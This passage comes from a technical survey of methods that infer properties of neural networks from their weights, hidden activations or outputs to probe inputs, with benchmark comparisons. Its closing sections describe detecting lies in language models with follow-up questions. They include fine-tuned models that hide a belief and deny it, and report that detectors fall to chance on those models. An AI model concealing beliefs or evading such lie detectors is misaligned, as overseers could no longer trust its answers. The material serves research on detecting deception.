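| HiddenProbe | 156 seconds |
| NFT | 165 seconds |
| Navon and colleagues' method | 175 seconds |

ProbeGen is slightly slower here than two of the methods that read the weights, and the slowest method takes less than twice as long as the fastest. The timings don't include Neural Graphs. With networks this small, much of the time is probably spent moving data and starting calculations rather than doing arithmetic. Wu and colleagues similarly found that a version of Neural Graphs needing 14.8 billion operations per INR took 9 milliseconds, while a version needing 2.1 billion took 12.

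Parameter-based methods also differ widely in training time. *What Linear Probes Miss* reports times for four of them on one graphics card, ranging from 95 to 656 seconds per epoch on the MNIST INRs. The fastest, a graph method, was more accurate than the slowest. Probing therefore clearly takes less compute than large graph models with probes, but its advantage over the other parameter-based methods is much less clear.

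Both approaches need a lot of computation for large models, because each probe requires a full run of the target and a graph method has to process every neuron and connection. *The Reference Matters*, which studies large image models, left out graph methods and others that respect permutation symmetry because they were too computationally demanding for its weight matrices.

### Where output-only probing falls behind

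In Sarangi and colleagues' comparison, ProbeGen trails a parameter-based method on four tasks. On one of them, which uses a larger set of CIFAR-10 INRs with several networks per image, ProbeGen scores 0.563 and a method based on NFT scores 0.634. The extra networks raise the scores of parameter-based methods (ScaleGMN from 0.388 to 0.570, NFN from 0.334 to 0.466) but leave ProbeGen's unchanged. This may be because training on several networks that store versions of the same image helps a parameter-based method learn which weight differences to ignore. Outputs contain few such differences, so ProbeGen would have less to gain.

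An ordinary image classifier given all 1,024 pixels would score far higher than ProbeGen's 63% on this task, so the outputs do contain the necessary information. ProbeGen uses only 128 points and passes them to an MLP that has no built-in information about which points are neighbours. More probes and a classifier suited to images would probably close the gap.

Wu and colleagues' second method, INR2JLS, reads the weights with DNG-Encoder and trains a decoder to redraw the stored image from the result. The decoder works from a grid of features, which a CNN then classifies. This reaches 73.2% accuracy on the larger CIFAR-10 set, ten points above the NFT-based method and 17 above ProbeGen. Accuracy falls to 54.5% without the component that arranges the features in a grid, and to 66.4% without the extra features for rotated and flipped versions of the image. Much of the advantage therefore seems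 to come from treating the task as image recognition, which a probing method could also do.

INR2JLS also scores 90.6% on Fashion-MNIST, but with ten INRs per image, so this figure isn't comparable with ProbeGen's 87.7%.

The second task is to rank CNNs trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, by accuracy. ProbeGen's tau is 0.873 and NFN's is 0.931, so ProbeGen orders 6.4% of pairs wrongly and NFN 3.5%. However, only one version of NFN reaches 0.931. Another version, which treats the input and output neurons differently, scores 0.856, and no other method that reads the weights exceeds 0.872. The result is therefore weak evidence about reading weights in general, and it is unclear why this version does so well.

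On the remaining two tasks, which concern small Transformers, the leading parameter-based method comes from *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (2026). It ranks digit classifiers with a tau of 0.911 and news classifiers with 0.914, compared with 0.898 and 0.885 for ProbeGen. The gap grows when Sarangi and colleagues keep only the Transformers that are more than 80% accurate:

| Method | Digits, all | Digits, above 80% | News, all | News, above 80% |
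|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP on the flat weights | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.879 | 0.862 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.860 | 0.884 | 0.859 | 0.872 |
| Best parameter-based method | 0.911 | 0.892 | 0.914 | 0.896 |
| ProbeGen | 0.898 | 0.851 | 0.885 | 0.855 |
| HiddenProbe | 0.920 | 0.898 | 0.916 | 0.901 |

Among the accurate Transformers, ProbeGen does worse than two standard methods that don't account for symmetry. This test is more relevant to someone choosing between models, since most people can already rule out a classifier that barely works.

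Any single explanation for all four results is conjecture. The 128 outputs may contain too little of the relevant information. For the Transformers, this would fit the earlier finding that much of ProbeGen's success at predicting accuracy comes from how confident the networks are. Confidence easily separates failed networks from working ones, but it may be a poor guide to which of two good networks is better. For the INRs, 128 points may be enough to recognise a digit but not a small photograph. Neither explanation obviously applies to SVHN, where ProbeGen did as well as every parameter-based method but one.

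Sarangi and colleagues also ran ProbeGen themselves on all four of these tasks, whereas ProbeGen leads on all four benchmarks that its developers chose. They tuned it carefully, trying the same 27 combinations of training settings as for their own method. But they trained it for 60 epochs to predict accuracy, while Kahana and colleagues used 150 on CIFAR10-GS, which is about the same size as the SVHN set. Longer training might have helped, though ProbeGen beat its rivals on the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST CNNs under the same conditions.

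### HiddenProbe

Sarangi and colleagues' own method, HiddenProbe, runs each network on learned probes, as ProbeGen does, but also records the hidden layers. For an INR it works as follows:

1. A shared linear generator produces 128 points, and a final tanh function keeps them inside the image.
2. The program runs the network on all the points and collects each hidden neuron's 128 activations in a list. It adds the list's mean, standard deviation, maximum and minimum.
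3. One linear map, shared by all neurons, turns each list into a vector called a token. A learned label marks which layer the neuron belongs to, but nothing marks its position within the layer.
4. A small Transformer processes the 64 neuron tokens together with a token for the network's outputs, and predicts the class.

Using hidden activations brings back the permutation problem that output-only probing avoids, but in a milder form. Reordering a layer's neurons rearranges the rows of one weight matrix and the columns of the next, but it only changes the order of the layer's lists of activations. A method that treats each layer's lists as an unordered set therefore needs no other correction for reordering.

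HiddenProbe keeps the outputs too because networks with the same hidden neurons can compute different functions, such as $|x|$ and $\max(0,x)$. With probes at $-1$, $0$ and $2$, the two hidden neurons of $|x|$ give the lists $(0,0,2)$ and $(1,0,0)$, in either order. The version of $\max(0,x)$ with the same hidden neurons gives the same two lists. The two networks differ only in the last layer's weights, so only their outputs, $(1,0,2)$ for $|x|$ and $(0,0,2)$ for $\max(0,x)$, distinguish them.

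For CNNs, HiddenProbe pools the channels within each layer and then combines the layers. For Transformers, it records the outputs of both blocks and the final normalised states for 256 probes. In the digit experiments, 192 of these probes are sequences of learned vectors and 64 are images.

The table lists its results with those of ProbeGen and the best parameter-based method without probes in the same comparison. INR scores are accuracies, and the rest are values of tau.

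| Task | Best parameter-based method | ProbeGen | HiddenProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST INR | 0.966 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| Fashion-MNIST INR | 0.808 | 0.877 | 0.886 |
| CIFAR-10 INR | 0.388 | 0.570 | 0.580 |
| CIFAR-10 INR, several per image | 0.634 | 0.563 | 0.606 |
| MNIST CNNs | 0.942 | 0.954 | 0.966 |
| Fashion-MNIST CNNs | 0.935 | 0.947 | 0.957 |
| SVHN CNNs | 0.931 | 0.873 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR10-GS | 0.941 | 0.957 | 0.965 |
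| CIFAR10 Wild Park | 0.874 | 0.932 | 0.940 |
| Digit Transformers | 0.911 | 0.898 | 0.920 |
| News Transformers | 0.914 | 0.885 | 0.916 |

HiddenProbe beats ProbeGen on every task, and it beats the parameter-based methods on every task except the larger CIFAR-10 set. There it trails the NFT-based method, and it trails INR2JLS by 13 points. Sarangi and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues' study for its CNN results but leave INR2JLS out of their INR comparison.

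Many of the gains over ProbeGen are small. On Wild Park the difference is 0.008 and each score has a standard error of 0.006, so it could easily be due to chance. The lead over the best parameter-based method on news Transformers is only 0.002. The clearest improvement is on SVHN, where the share of wrongly ordered pairs falls from 6.4% to 2.2%.

These results suggest that outputs on a small set of probes miss useful information that the hidden layers contain. The network's outputs on other inputs may still contain that information. For example, a CNN's accuracy depends entirely on its outputs for the test images, so the right inputs would reveal it. Recording the hidden layers gives more information per input, with 67 numbers for each point of a colour INR instead of three. Consistent with this, HiddenProbe generally matched ProbeGen in single runs while using half as many probes.

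HiddenProbe also replaces the MLP with a Transformer or other attention layers and adds summary statistics. On INRs, it keeps every probe inside the image, which might improve ProbeGen too. The two methods have equal numbers of adjustable parameters, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the hidden activations from that of these other changes. The results for Neural Graphs are a reason for caution, since that method also used hidden activations on learned probes and did worse than ProbeGen on all four benchmarks.

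HiddenProbe and parameter-based methods both need access to the target's internals, so of the three approaches, only output-only probing can test a model behind an ordinary interface. For an investigator who has the weights, HiddenProbe is the better choice on this evidence, though it takes about 40% longer to run on the MNIST INRs.

### How reliable the rankings are

Most of the figures for rival methods come from the papers that introduced them, not from new runs under common conditions. The same method can score very differently in different studies. Without probes, the Transformer version of Neural Graphs identifies 92.4% of MNIST INRs in Sarangi and colleagues' table, but only 83.4% in Wu and colleagues' experiment. With 64 probes, a larger model and ten INRs per image, it reaches 96.8%. Differences of one or two points between methods from different papers therefore mean little. ProbeGen's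 leads of 18 points on CIFAR-10 INRs and 0.058 on Wild Park are harder to attribute to such variation.

The networks are also tiny by current standards, and even the Transformers have only two blocks with 32 channels each. Han and colleagues note that researchers have tested most weight-space methods only on small or medium-sized networks, and that the field lacks standard benchmarks and measures. They describe the two families as complementary, since one captures the structure of the weights and the other behaviour, and they don't rank them.

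All eleven tasks in the table involve determining either what image a network stores or how accurate the network is. Both properties depend directly on the network's outputs, which favours probing. The results may not hold for properties that appear in the outputs only indirectly, such as the optimiser, or only on rare inputs, such as a backdoor.

Predicting accuracy has another weakness as a test, because a method could score well by recognising training settings that affect accuracy, such as a learning rate that usually ruins a network. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) measures how much this could matter with a baseline that ranks networks from their training settings alone. The main benchmarks have no such baseline, so it is unclear how much a method with a tau of 0.95 has learned about individual networks beyond their training settings.

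The same study tests whether graph methods trained on CNNs of one width can rank wider ones. In its standard setting, the methods predicted neither the accuracies of CIFAR-10 networks nor their order. So a graph method can accept any architecture but still be unable to predict the accuracy of networks unlike those it trained on. Probing could fail in the same way, since wider networks may respond differently to the same probes.

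## What output-only probes cannot determine

A finite set of probes can miss a backdoor trigger or a narrow bump in a ReLU network, but some other input would reveal it. Other limits would remain even if an investigator could record a network's output for every possible input. The most basic is that outputs cannot distinguish two networks that compute the same function in different ways.

### Same function, different mechanism

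The network $f_1(x)=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$ computes $|x|$ with two hidden neurons. This one computes it with three:

$$f_2(x)=2\max(0,x)-\max(0,x+1)+\max(0,-x-1)+1.$$

The last three terms always add up to $-x$, so $f_2(x)=2\max(0,x)-x=|x|$. Both networks return $(1,0,2)$ at the probes $-1$, $0$ and $2$, and they agree on every other input. A property classifier therefore makes the same prediction for both, so if the networks differ in the property, it is wrong about one of them.

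Herrmann and colleagues note that a probing method can't distinguish two recurrent networks that compute the same function with different algorithms, so it can't represent every property of the weights. An MLP that takes the flattened weights as input can in principle represent them all, but it learns poorly from this input. Parameter-based methods that use only layer statistics are also limited, because they can't distinguish networks that have the same statistics but behave differently.

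The difference between $f_1$ and $f_2$ matters if someone trains them further. Suppose a program takes one gradient step to lower the output at $x=1$ towards 0.5. It minimises half the squared error with a step size of 0.1 and adjusts only the output weights:

| | Hidden values at $x=1$ | Output weights before | Output weights after | Output at $x=-0.5$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.95, 1) | 0.50 |
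| $f_2$ | (1, 2, 0) | (2, −1, 1) | (1.95, −1.1, 1) | 0.45 |

The step leaves $f_1$ correct at $-0.5$ but makes $f_2$ less accurate there. This loss of earlier learning when a network trains on new data is called catastrophic forgetting.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared hand-built networks for $|x|$ with networks of the same size that had learned the function by gradient descent. They trained each network on positive inputs only, lowering the target's slope from 1 to 0.25 in small steps and then raising it back to 1. After 20 rounds, the hand-built networks had much smaller errors on negative inputs. The hand-built networks lost this advantage when the new target was a saw-tooth wave, which doesn't share the symmetry of $|x|$.

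However, these networks did not compute exactly the same function at the start. The trained ones matched $|x|$ only on the interval they were trained on, so probing outside that interval could distinguish the two kinds.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer match, with networks that draw pictures. Some come from Picbreeder, a system in which people bred images by choosing which ones to develop further. A small network draws each image by taking a pixel's position and returning its colour, much like an INR. Kumar and colleagues trained other networks by gradient descent to draw the same images, then compared the hidden neurons. Two networks that draw the same skull build it very differently. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network smoothly opens the skull's mouth, while similar changes in the network trained by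 gradient descent usually just distort the picture.

Lehman and Stanley also added spare neurons to Picbreeder networks, with outgoing weights so close to zero that the pictures stayed the same. The more neurons they added, the more the networks forgot during later training, on every picture they tried. Since the enlarged networks started with practically the same outputs as the originals, a network's tendency to forget can't depend on its function alone.

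Earlier work measured forgetting from outputs, but only after training the networks further. An investigator who is allowed to fine-tune a target could likewise probe it before and after fine-tuning. An investigator with access to the hidden layers could more easily tell $f_1$ and $f_2$ apart by comparing their hidden values at $x=-1$, which are $(0,1)$ in $f_1$ and $(0,0,0)$ in $f_2$.

### Properties of the function and traces of training

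A network's outputs on a test set determine its accuracy on that set exactly, because accuracy depends only on the function the network computes. Outputs cannot determine the number of layers, the size of the weights or the choice of optimiser, since these can differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, Kumar and colleagues converted the irregular Picbreeder networks into ordinary layered ones that compute exactly the same function, so no output could show which version an investigator was querying.

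Oh and colleagues predicted the optimiser and batch size of digit classifiers from their outputs better than chance. This was possible because training settings affect which function a network learns. Dropout is especially easy to detect because the outputs of networks trained with it form clusters.

Such marks may be only statistical, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. Suppose optimiser A leads to function $F$ in 80% of training runs and to $G$ in the other 20%, while optimiser B leads to $F$ in 30% and to $G$ in 70%. If the two optimisers are equally common, the best rule is to answer A for $F$ and B for $G$. It is right

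$$\tfrac12(0.8+0.7)=75\%$$

of the time. Once the probes can distinguish $F$ from $G$, adding more of them doesn't help, because some networks trained with different optimisers compute the same function.

Nobody has measured this ceiling on accuracy for real training settings. Oh and colleagues predicted batch size with 50.4% accuracy using ordinary images and 54.3% using optimised ones, so the result with ordinary images was below the ceiling. How much further accuracy could rise is unknown.

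### Outputs that do not line up

A response vector assumes that each output position means the same thing in every network. Suppose a classifier lists its classes as cat, dog, horse and returns these probabilities on two probes:

$$(0.7,\,0.2,\,0.1),\qquad(0.1,\,0.3,\,0.6).$$

A second classifier is identical except that it lists the classes as dog, horse, cat. The response vectors are

$$(0.7,\,0.2,\,0.1,\,0.1,\,0.3,\,0.6)\quad\text{and}\quad(0.2,\,0.1,\,0.7,\,0.3,\,0.6,\,0.1).$$

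All six entries differ, even though the two classifiers give every image the same label. The permutation problem also occurs at the output layer, where three classes can be ordered in six ways and ten classes in more than three million. Kahana and colleagues acknowledge that ProbeGen can't handle collections of models that order their classes differently, or collections in which each model has its own set of classes.

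An investigator who knows the class names can put shared classes in the same order, but public models often lack this information. Kahana, Nathan and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million Hugging Face model pages in *Can this Model Also Recognize Dogs?*. More than 30% of the models had no description, and another 28.9% had an empty one or an unfilled template.

Another option is to sort the probabilities for each probe from highest to lowest. Both classifiers above then give $(0.7,0.2,0.1)$ and $(0.6,0.3,0.1)$. Sorting keeps the confidence values, which are often enough to predict accuracy, but removes which class each probability belongs to, so the sorted vectors no longer show that the two probes got different answers.

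### Describing each output separately

Kahana, Nathan and colleagues' own method, ProbeLog, gives every output unit its own vector instead of making one for the whole network. For unit $i$ of network $f$, the vector is

$$\phi(f,i)=\big(f(p_1)_i,\,f(p_2)_i,\,\dots,\,f(p_n)_i\big).$$

In the example, the cat unit has the vector $(0.7,0.1)$ in both classifiers, regardless of its position. The other classes also no longer matter much, so a network that separates dogs from cats can match one that separates dogs from lions.

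The method is for finding models that recognise a given concept. A search works as follows:

1. The program runs every model on the same 4,000 photographs, chosen at random and not optimised.
2. It rescales each unit's vector to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. For a query unit, it picks the photographs that gave the highest values and compares other units on those photographs only.
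4. For a text query such as "dog", it uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The scores for the 4,000 photographs take the place of the query unit's vector.

Changing the third step to compare units on all the photographs lowered accuracy for text searches from 43.8% to 16.9%, probably because a unit's values are unreliable on images unrelated to its class.

The researchers built one collection of 1,500 models trained on subsets of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and another of 71 models from Hugging Face. The table gives the share of searches that found a correct match. It also includes a baseline that averages each model's unit vectors into one.

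| Query | Collection searched | Averaged vectors, first result | ProbeLog, first result | ProbeLog, first five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of an ImageNet model | ImageNet models | 0% | 72.8% | 92.6% |
| Unit of an ImageNet model | Hugging Face models | 13.9% | 26.1% | 43.6% |
| Unit of a Hugging Face model | ImageNet models | 21.0% | 40.6% | 58.6% |
| Text | ImageNet models | 0% | 43.8% | 68.0% |
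| Text | Hugging Face models | 17.8% | 34.0% | 53.7% |

Random guessing would pick the right ImageNet class about 0.1% of the time, so these are strong results for unlabeled outputs. The averaged baseline is weak, though, because averaging over unrelated classes removes most of what distinguishes one model from another.

The results depend on the choice of probes. Dead leaves images work well for predicting accuracy, but they found the right ImageNet class for only 1.0% of text queries, compared with 55.4% for photographs from ImageNet. The researchers expect everyday photographs to fail for distant subjects such as medical images. The method also needs outputs that stand for concepts, so it doesn't apply directly to models that generate images or text.

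ProbeLog solves the ordering problem for questions about a single class. To predict a property of the whole network, an investigator would still have to combine the vectors in a way that ignores their order, for example with a classifier that treats them as a set.

### Probing one hidden layer

An investigator who has the weights can bypass the output layer. *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues, 2024) introduces ProbeX, which multiplies one layer's weight matrix $X$ by learned vectors $u_1,\dots,u_r$. These vectors serve as probes, but they enter the network at a hidden layer and pass through only one matrix. A shared matrix compresses each product $Xu_j$, a ReLU follows, and further learned matrices combine the results into a prediction.

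Working inside the network should bring back the problem of neuron permutation. Horwitz and colleagues reduce it by comparing only models from the same "tree", that is, models fine-tuned from a common ancestor. Fine-tuning presumably leaves most neurons in their original roles, so the same position has roughly the same meaning across models in a tree.

In one experiment, a linear classifier used the weights of small image classifiers to predict which 25 of 50 possible classes each had been trained on. Its accuracy was 84.4% when all the models shared one ancestor, which had trained for only one epoch and on different classes. When each model had started from different random weights, accuracy was 50.2%, about what guessing would give. Adding models with other ancestors to the linear classifier's training data made its predictions for the first group worse.

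A predictor trained on one tree of models, all descended from the same ancestor, doesn't work on another tree, so each new tree needs its own set of labelled models. Relatively few predictors could still cover many models, because 20 trees contain half of the roughly 250,000 Hugging Face models that Horwitz and colleagues analysed.

For larger tests they built Model Jungle, a collection of 14,000 fine-tuned models. It includes 4,000 image classifiers, 1,000 from each of four ancestors: ResNet-101 and three vision Transformers with different pretraining (supervised ViT, MAE and DINO). Each classifier learned 50 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, and the task is to predict, for each class, whether the model learned it. Guessing is right 50% of the time. ProbeX scored between 70.5% and 88.5%. A linear classifier on the same layer's weights scored between 61.4% and 71.3% and needed at least 25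 times as many parameters as ProbeX.

The classes a model recognises are largely a property of its function, so Model Jungle doesn't test whether ProbeX can detect differences in mechanism. An investigator could also identify these classes by showing each classifier labelled CIFAR-100 images. Probing a single layer is useful here because it requires no images, doesn't depend on the order of the outputs and avoids running the whole model.

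### The blind spot of single-layer probing

Collect the vectors $u_j$ as the columns of a matrix $U$. The products are then $XU$, and for any matrix $Z$ with $ZU=0$,

$$(X+Z)U=XU.$$

ProbeX therefore can't distinguish $X$ from $X+Z$. Take a single vector $u=(1,1)^T$ and

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad Z=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad X+Z=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\3&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

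Both $X$ and $X+Z$ map $u$ to $(3,7)^T$, because $Z$ adds 1 to one weight and subtracts 1 from its neighbour. In a layer with 768 inputs, 128 vectors leave at least 640 independent directions in which a neuron's weights can change without affecting the products.

*What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) proposes MVProbe, which adds three products to $XU$, each with its own learned vectors:

- **The transpose, $X^TV$:** This probes the layer from the output side. With $v=(1,0)^T$, it gives $(1,2)^T$ for $X$ and $(2,1)^T$ for $X+Z$.
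- **The column Gram matrix, $X^TXZ'$:** The entries of $X^TX$ measure how similar the outgoing weights of two inputs are. Multiplying it by the old vector $u$ gives $(24,34)^T$ for $X$, while the same calculation for $X+Z$ gives $(27,31)^T$.
- **The row Gram matrix, $XX^TW$:** The entries of $XX^T$ compare the incoming weights of two output neurons in the same way.

Here $V$, $Z'$ and $W$ are the learned vectors for each product. Products with a Gram matrix can be much larger than the others, so MVProbe rescales all four results to the same mean and spread before feeding them to a classifier.

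The study proves that the extra products can separate some matrices that $XU$ can't, but some different matrices still give identical results. This must happen for a layer of 768 by 768 weights, for example, because the four products give only 393,216 numbers and the layer has 589,824 weights. This matters in practice only if the differences that the learned vectors miss are relevant to the property.

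The table shows how often each method was right about whether a Model Jungle classifier had learned a class.

| Method | ResNet | Supervised ViT | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatNN | 55.2% | 55.8% | 54.8% | 55.7% |
| ProbeX | 81.6% | 88.1% | 77.1% | 72.5% |
| ProbeX with four times as many vectors | 87.2% | 90.3% | 77.3% | 73.3% |
| MVProbe, $XU$ only | 90.4% | 89.1% | 78.4% | 74.2% |
| MVProbe, $XU$ and $X^TV$ | 91.2% | 89.9% | 79.7% | 76.0% |
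| MVProbe, all four products | 92.2% | 92.3% | 81.6% | 78.3% |

MVProbe beats ProbeX on every ancestor, but the blind spot explains only part of the gain. On ResNet, MVProbe with $XU$ alone leads ProbeX by almost nine points. Both use the same product, so that gain must come from other changes, such as the rescaling and the different classifier. The ResNet layer also has only 256 inputs, so the 512 vectors in the larger version of ProbeX should leave no blind spot, yet it still trails by five points. On the three Transformers, the extra products add between three and four points to $XU$ alone.

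The evidence for the extra products is stronger on the other part of Model Jungle, 10,000 versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Each is fine-tuned on a few pictures of one ImageNet class, and the task is to name the class. With all 1,000 classes and five models per class, ProbeX identified 35.8% of the classes and MVProbe 97.9%. On layers where ProbeX scored below 26%, MVProbe did no better with only $XU$ and $X^TV$, at 9.8% to 20.6%, but with all four products it scored 61.7% to 89.8%.

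### Locating a property, and editing or generating weights

Outputs can't show where in a network a computation takes place. For example,

$$\max\big(0,\;2\max(0,x)\big)=\max\big(0,\;\max(0,2x)\big)$$

for every $x$. The left-hand network doubles its input in the second layer and the right-hand one in the first, and no choice of probes can distinguish them.

An investigator can compare layers by training a single-layer predictor on each one. Horwitz and colleagues found that the most informative layer differed between MAE and supervised ViT, which share an architecture, and they suggest that layers serve different functions in the two models. But which layer scores higher also depends on the probing method. On ResNet, ProbeX did better at layer 59 than at layer 67 (83.2% to 81.6%), while MVProbe did better at layer 67 (92.2% to 88.4%). A high score shows that a property is easy to predict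 from a layer's weights, but the layer may not produce the corresponding behaviour.

Kahana and colleagues also rule out using ProbeGen to edit or generate weights, because it uses only a network's inputs and outputs. An editing method must assign a change to each weight, and the response vector doesn't show which weights produced it. Architectures that respect permutation symmetry can assign these changes because their layers return one number per weight.

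An investigator who has a network's weights can still use its outputs to guide changes to it, as in Harb and colleagues' work on policies. Outputs can also serve as a target for training a new network, as in Faccio and colleagues' work. But in both cases ordinary gradient descent finds the weights, and the resulting mechanism may differ from the original.

### The cost of training probes on large models

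Testing a target network takes only forward passes, but optimising the probes also takes backward passes through every network in the population in every epoch.

Training 128 probes for 30 epochs on 700 of the Model Jungle classifiers from one ancestor would take $700\times128\times30$, or about 2.7 million, forward passes through a full model and as many backward passes. The backward passes would each require somewhat less computation than in ordinary training because they don't compute gradients for the weights. Testing a new model would then take 128 forward passes.

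Kahana and colleagues note that each training step involves several models at once, and that models such as CLIP or Stable Diffusion would need a new solution. Memory is the easier part, because a program can process the models one at a time and add up the gradients before updating the probes. But the program still has to do as much computation, and it has to reload every model in each epoch. The 1,500 ImageNet models in the ProbeLog experiments take up 400 gigabytes.

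With fixed probes, the program can load each model once and keep only its outputs, which take up 1.4 gigabytes for those 1,500 models and 8,000 photographs. But ProbeLog needs thousands of random photographs because they are less efficient than optimised probes. Running 700 models on 4,000 photographs takes 2.8 million forward passes, about as many as in the training example, but no backward passes. Each new model then takes 4,000 forward passes instead of 128. This comparison is rough because the two methods do different jobs.

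Kahana and colleagues lacked the resources to run ProbeLog on a million models, which would take four billion passes. To reduce the number of passes, they ran each model on a random subset of the photographs and estimated the missing outputs with matrix completion, a technique that recommender systems use to predict film ratings. It works because similar units respond similarly to the same photographs. Accuracy stayed about the same with less than a third of the passes, as long as each model was run on at least about 400 photographs.

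Single-layer probing takes much less compute, since it replaces a pass through the model with a few matrix products. Training ProbeX on one layer takes under ten minutes on a small graphics card. But the investigator doesn't know in advance which layer is best, so Horwitz and colleagues trained a separate predictor on every layer to find it. For the 105 layers of ResNet-101, that could take up to about 17 hours, and the investigator has to repeat the search for each new ancestor.

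## Fixed questions put to language models

An investigator can probe a language model like any other network, by sending it a fixed list of prompts and classifying the answers. Oh and colleagues trained thousands of digit classifiers to get labelled examples, but training thousands of large language models is too expensive, so the examples have to come from somewhere else.

The source of the labelled examples depends on what the investigator wants to predict. If the target is a property of the model, such as which model runs behind an application or whether someone has altered it, the examples are answers from a few existing models, often under many different settings. The target may also be the model's present state, such as whether its last answer was a lie or a mistake. In that case one model can supply thousands of examples, one per conversation, because a language model's output depends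 on the whole conversation so far.

### Turning answers into numbers

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and a program then picks one. Some interfaces return the probabilities of the likeliest tokens, while others return only the text. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, build the response vector from the probability of "yes". If $x$ is the original prompt, $a$ the model's answer and $q_j$ the $j$-th follow-up question, the $j$-th entry is

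$$z_j=P(\text{yes}\mid x,a,q_j).$$

Each question comes directly after the answer, in its own copy of the conversation, so the follow-ups can't affect one another. Logistic regression then turns the vector into a prediction using learned weights $w_j$ and a constant $b$:

$$P(\text{label}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_j w_jz_j)}}.$$

Suppose the label is "the answer was correct" and the questions are three examples from Sam and colleagues: "Do you think your answer is correct?", "Are you able to explain your answer?" and "Are your responses free from bias?" Let the weights be 4, 2 and −1, and $b=-3$.

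| | Probabilities of "yes" | Weighted sum | Predicted chance of being correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 | 3.6 + 1.6 − 0.6 − 3 = 1.6 | 83% |
| Second answer | 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 | 2.2 + 1.2 − 0.7 − 3 = −0.3 | 43% |

In both cases "yes" is the more likely reply to every question. An investigator who recorded only the more likely reply would get $(1,1,1)$ both times and couldn't tell the two answers apart, much as Oh and colleagues lost most of their signal when they kept only the top digit.

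If the interface doesn't return probabilities, the investigator can ask each question $k$ times and use the share of "yes" replies as the estimate. For a true probability of 0.55, the standard error is 0.16 with ten samples and 0.05 with a hundred. Asking 50 questions ten times each takes 500 short queries per answer. When Sam and colleagues simulated this sampling using GPT-3.5's reported probabilities, the AUC fell by less than 0.02.

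Sampling also depends on the temperature $T$, a setting that controls how random the output is. It changes the probability of "yes" from $p$ to

$$\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T}+(1-p)^{1/T}}.$$

At $T=0.5$, a probability of 0.55 becomes 0.60. As $T$ approaches zero, it approaches 1, so a service that fixes the temperature at zero gives the same reply every time the investigator asks the question.

### Detecting lies with unrelated questions

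In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) used follow-up questions to detect lies. They counted a false answer as a lie only if the model answered the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt, which excludes honest mistakes. They hypothesized that a model that has just lied will answer later questions differently, even unrelated ones.

They wrote 48 yes-or-no questions without tuning them. Of these, 24 concern lying, 10 are factual ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?"), and 14 are ambiguous or meaningless, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. The response vector contains the 48 replies as zeros and ones. They collected 1,280 lies and 1,280 honest answers by instructing GPT-3.5 to lie or tell the truth. They trained a logistic regression on 70% of these examples and applied it unchanged to other situations.

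| Source of the lies | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, new instructions to lie | 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5, told to lie about one topic only | 0.98 |
| GPT-3.5, role-play with a motive to lie but no instruction | 0.76 |
| GPT-3.5, agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.42 |
| Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-7B, instructed to lie | 0.88 and 0.80 |
| GPT-3, four versions fine-tuned to lie | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| LLaMA-30B, four versions fine-tuned to lie | 0.75 to 1.00 |
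| LLaMA-7B, five versions fine-tuned to lie | 0.46 to 1.00 |

The classifier was trained on one model, so its transfer to others is impressive, and Pacchiardi and colleagues say they don't fully understand it. Asking "Did you just lie?" failed because GPT-3.5 never answered yes after lying.

Replacing the binary replies with the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" helped in nearly every test. It raised the AUC for wrong suggestions from 0.42 to 0.74. In role-play, it raised the AUC of a classifier using only the ambiguous questions from 0.62 to 0.81.

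The classifier seems to measure a tendency to keep lying rather than the lie itself. Across a range of prompts, its score correlated at 0.84 to 0.96 with how likely the model was to lie in its next replies. It raised false alarms when the prompt told the model to lie but the model had not yet lied, and it missed lies when the prompt told the model to be truthful from then on. This would explain the weaker result in role-play. A model can play a pet seller who hides a breed's health problems and still answer correctly when asked where Venezuela is. A classifier given only the replies to factual questions scored 0.53 in role-play, close to guessing.

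### Lie detection on newer models

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the test for the UK AI Security Institute on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They trained a separate classifier for each model, using 50 unrelated questions and log-probability differences. To produce the lies, they used 64 system prompts (instructions that an operator places before a conversation) that gave the models various reasons to lie. Half the prompts also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged.

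The 2023 method has continued to work on these prompted lies. It and the three other detectors in the study did better on more capable models.

Cooney and colleagues also fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to hide something, producing 13 models in all. One of these states in its reasoning text that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers discarded any answer from the fine-tuned models if the reasoning text showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, because a model that has only learned to recite a false sentence isn't lying by their definition. They found little evidence that earlier models fine-tuned to lie met this standard.

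On the 13 models, the method's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was 0.50, the same as guessing. It was 0.85 for prompted lies on the original models. A badly chosen threshold explains only part of this drop, since the AUC also fell, from 0.93 to 0.62. Two detectors that read hidden activations fell to 0.52 and 0.65. A language model that read the reasoning text scored 0.82, but the researchers had kept only answers whose reasoning reveals the belief, which favours this detector.

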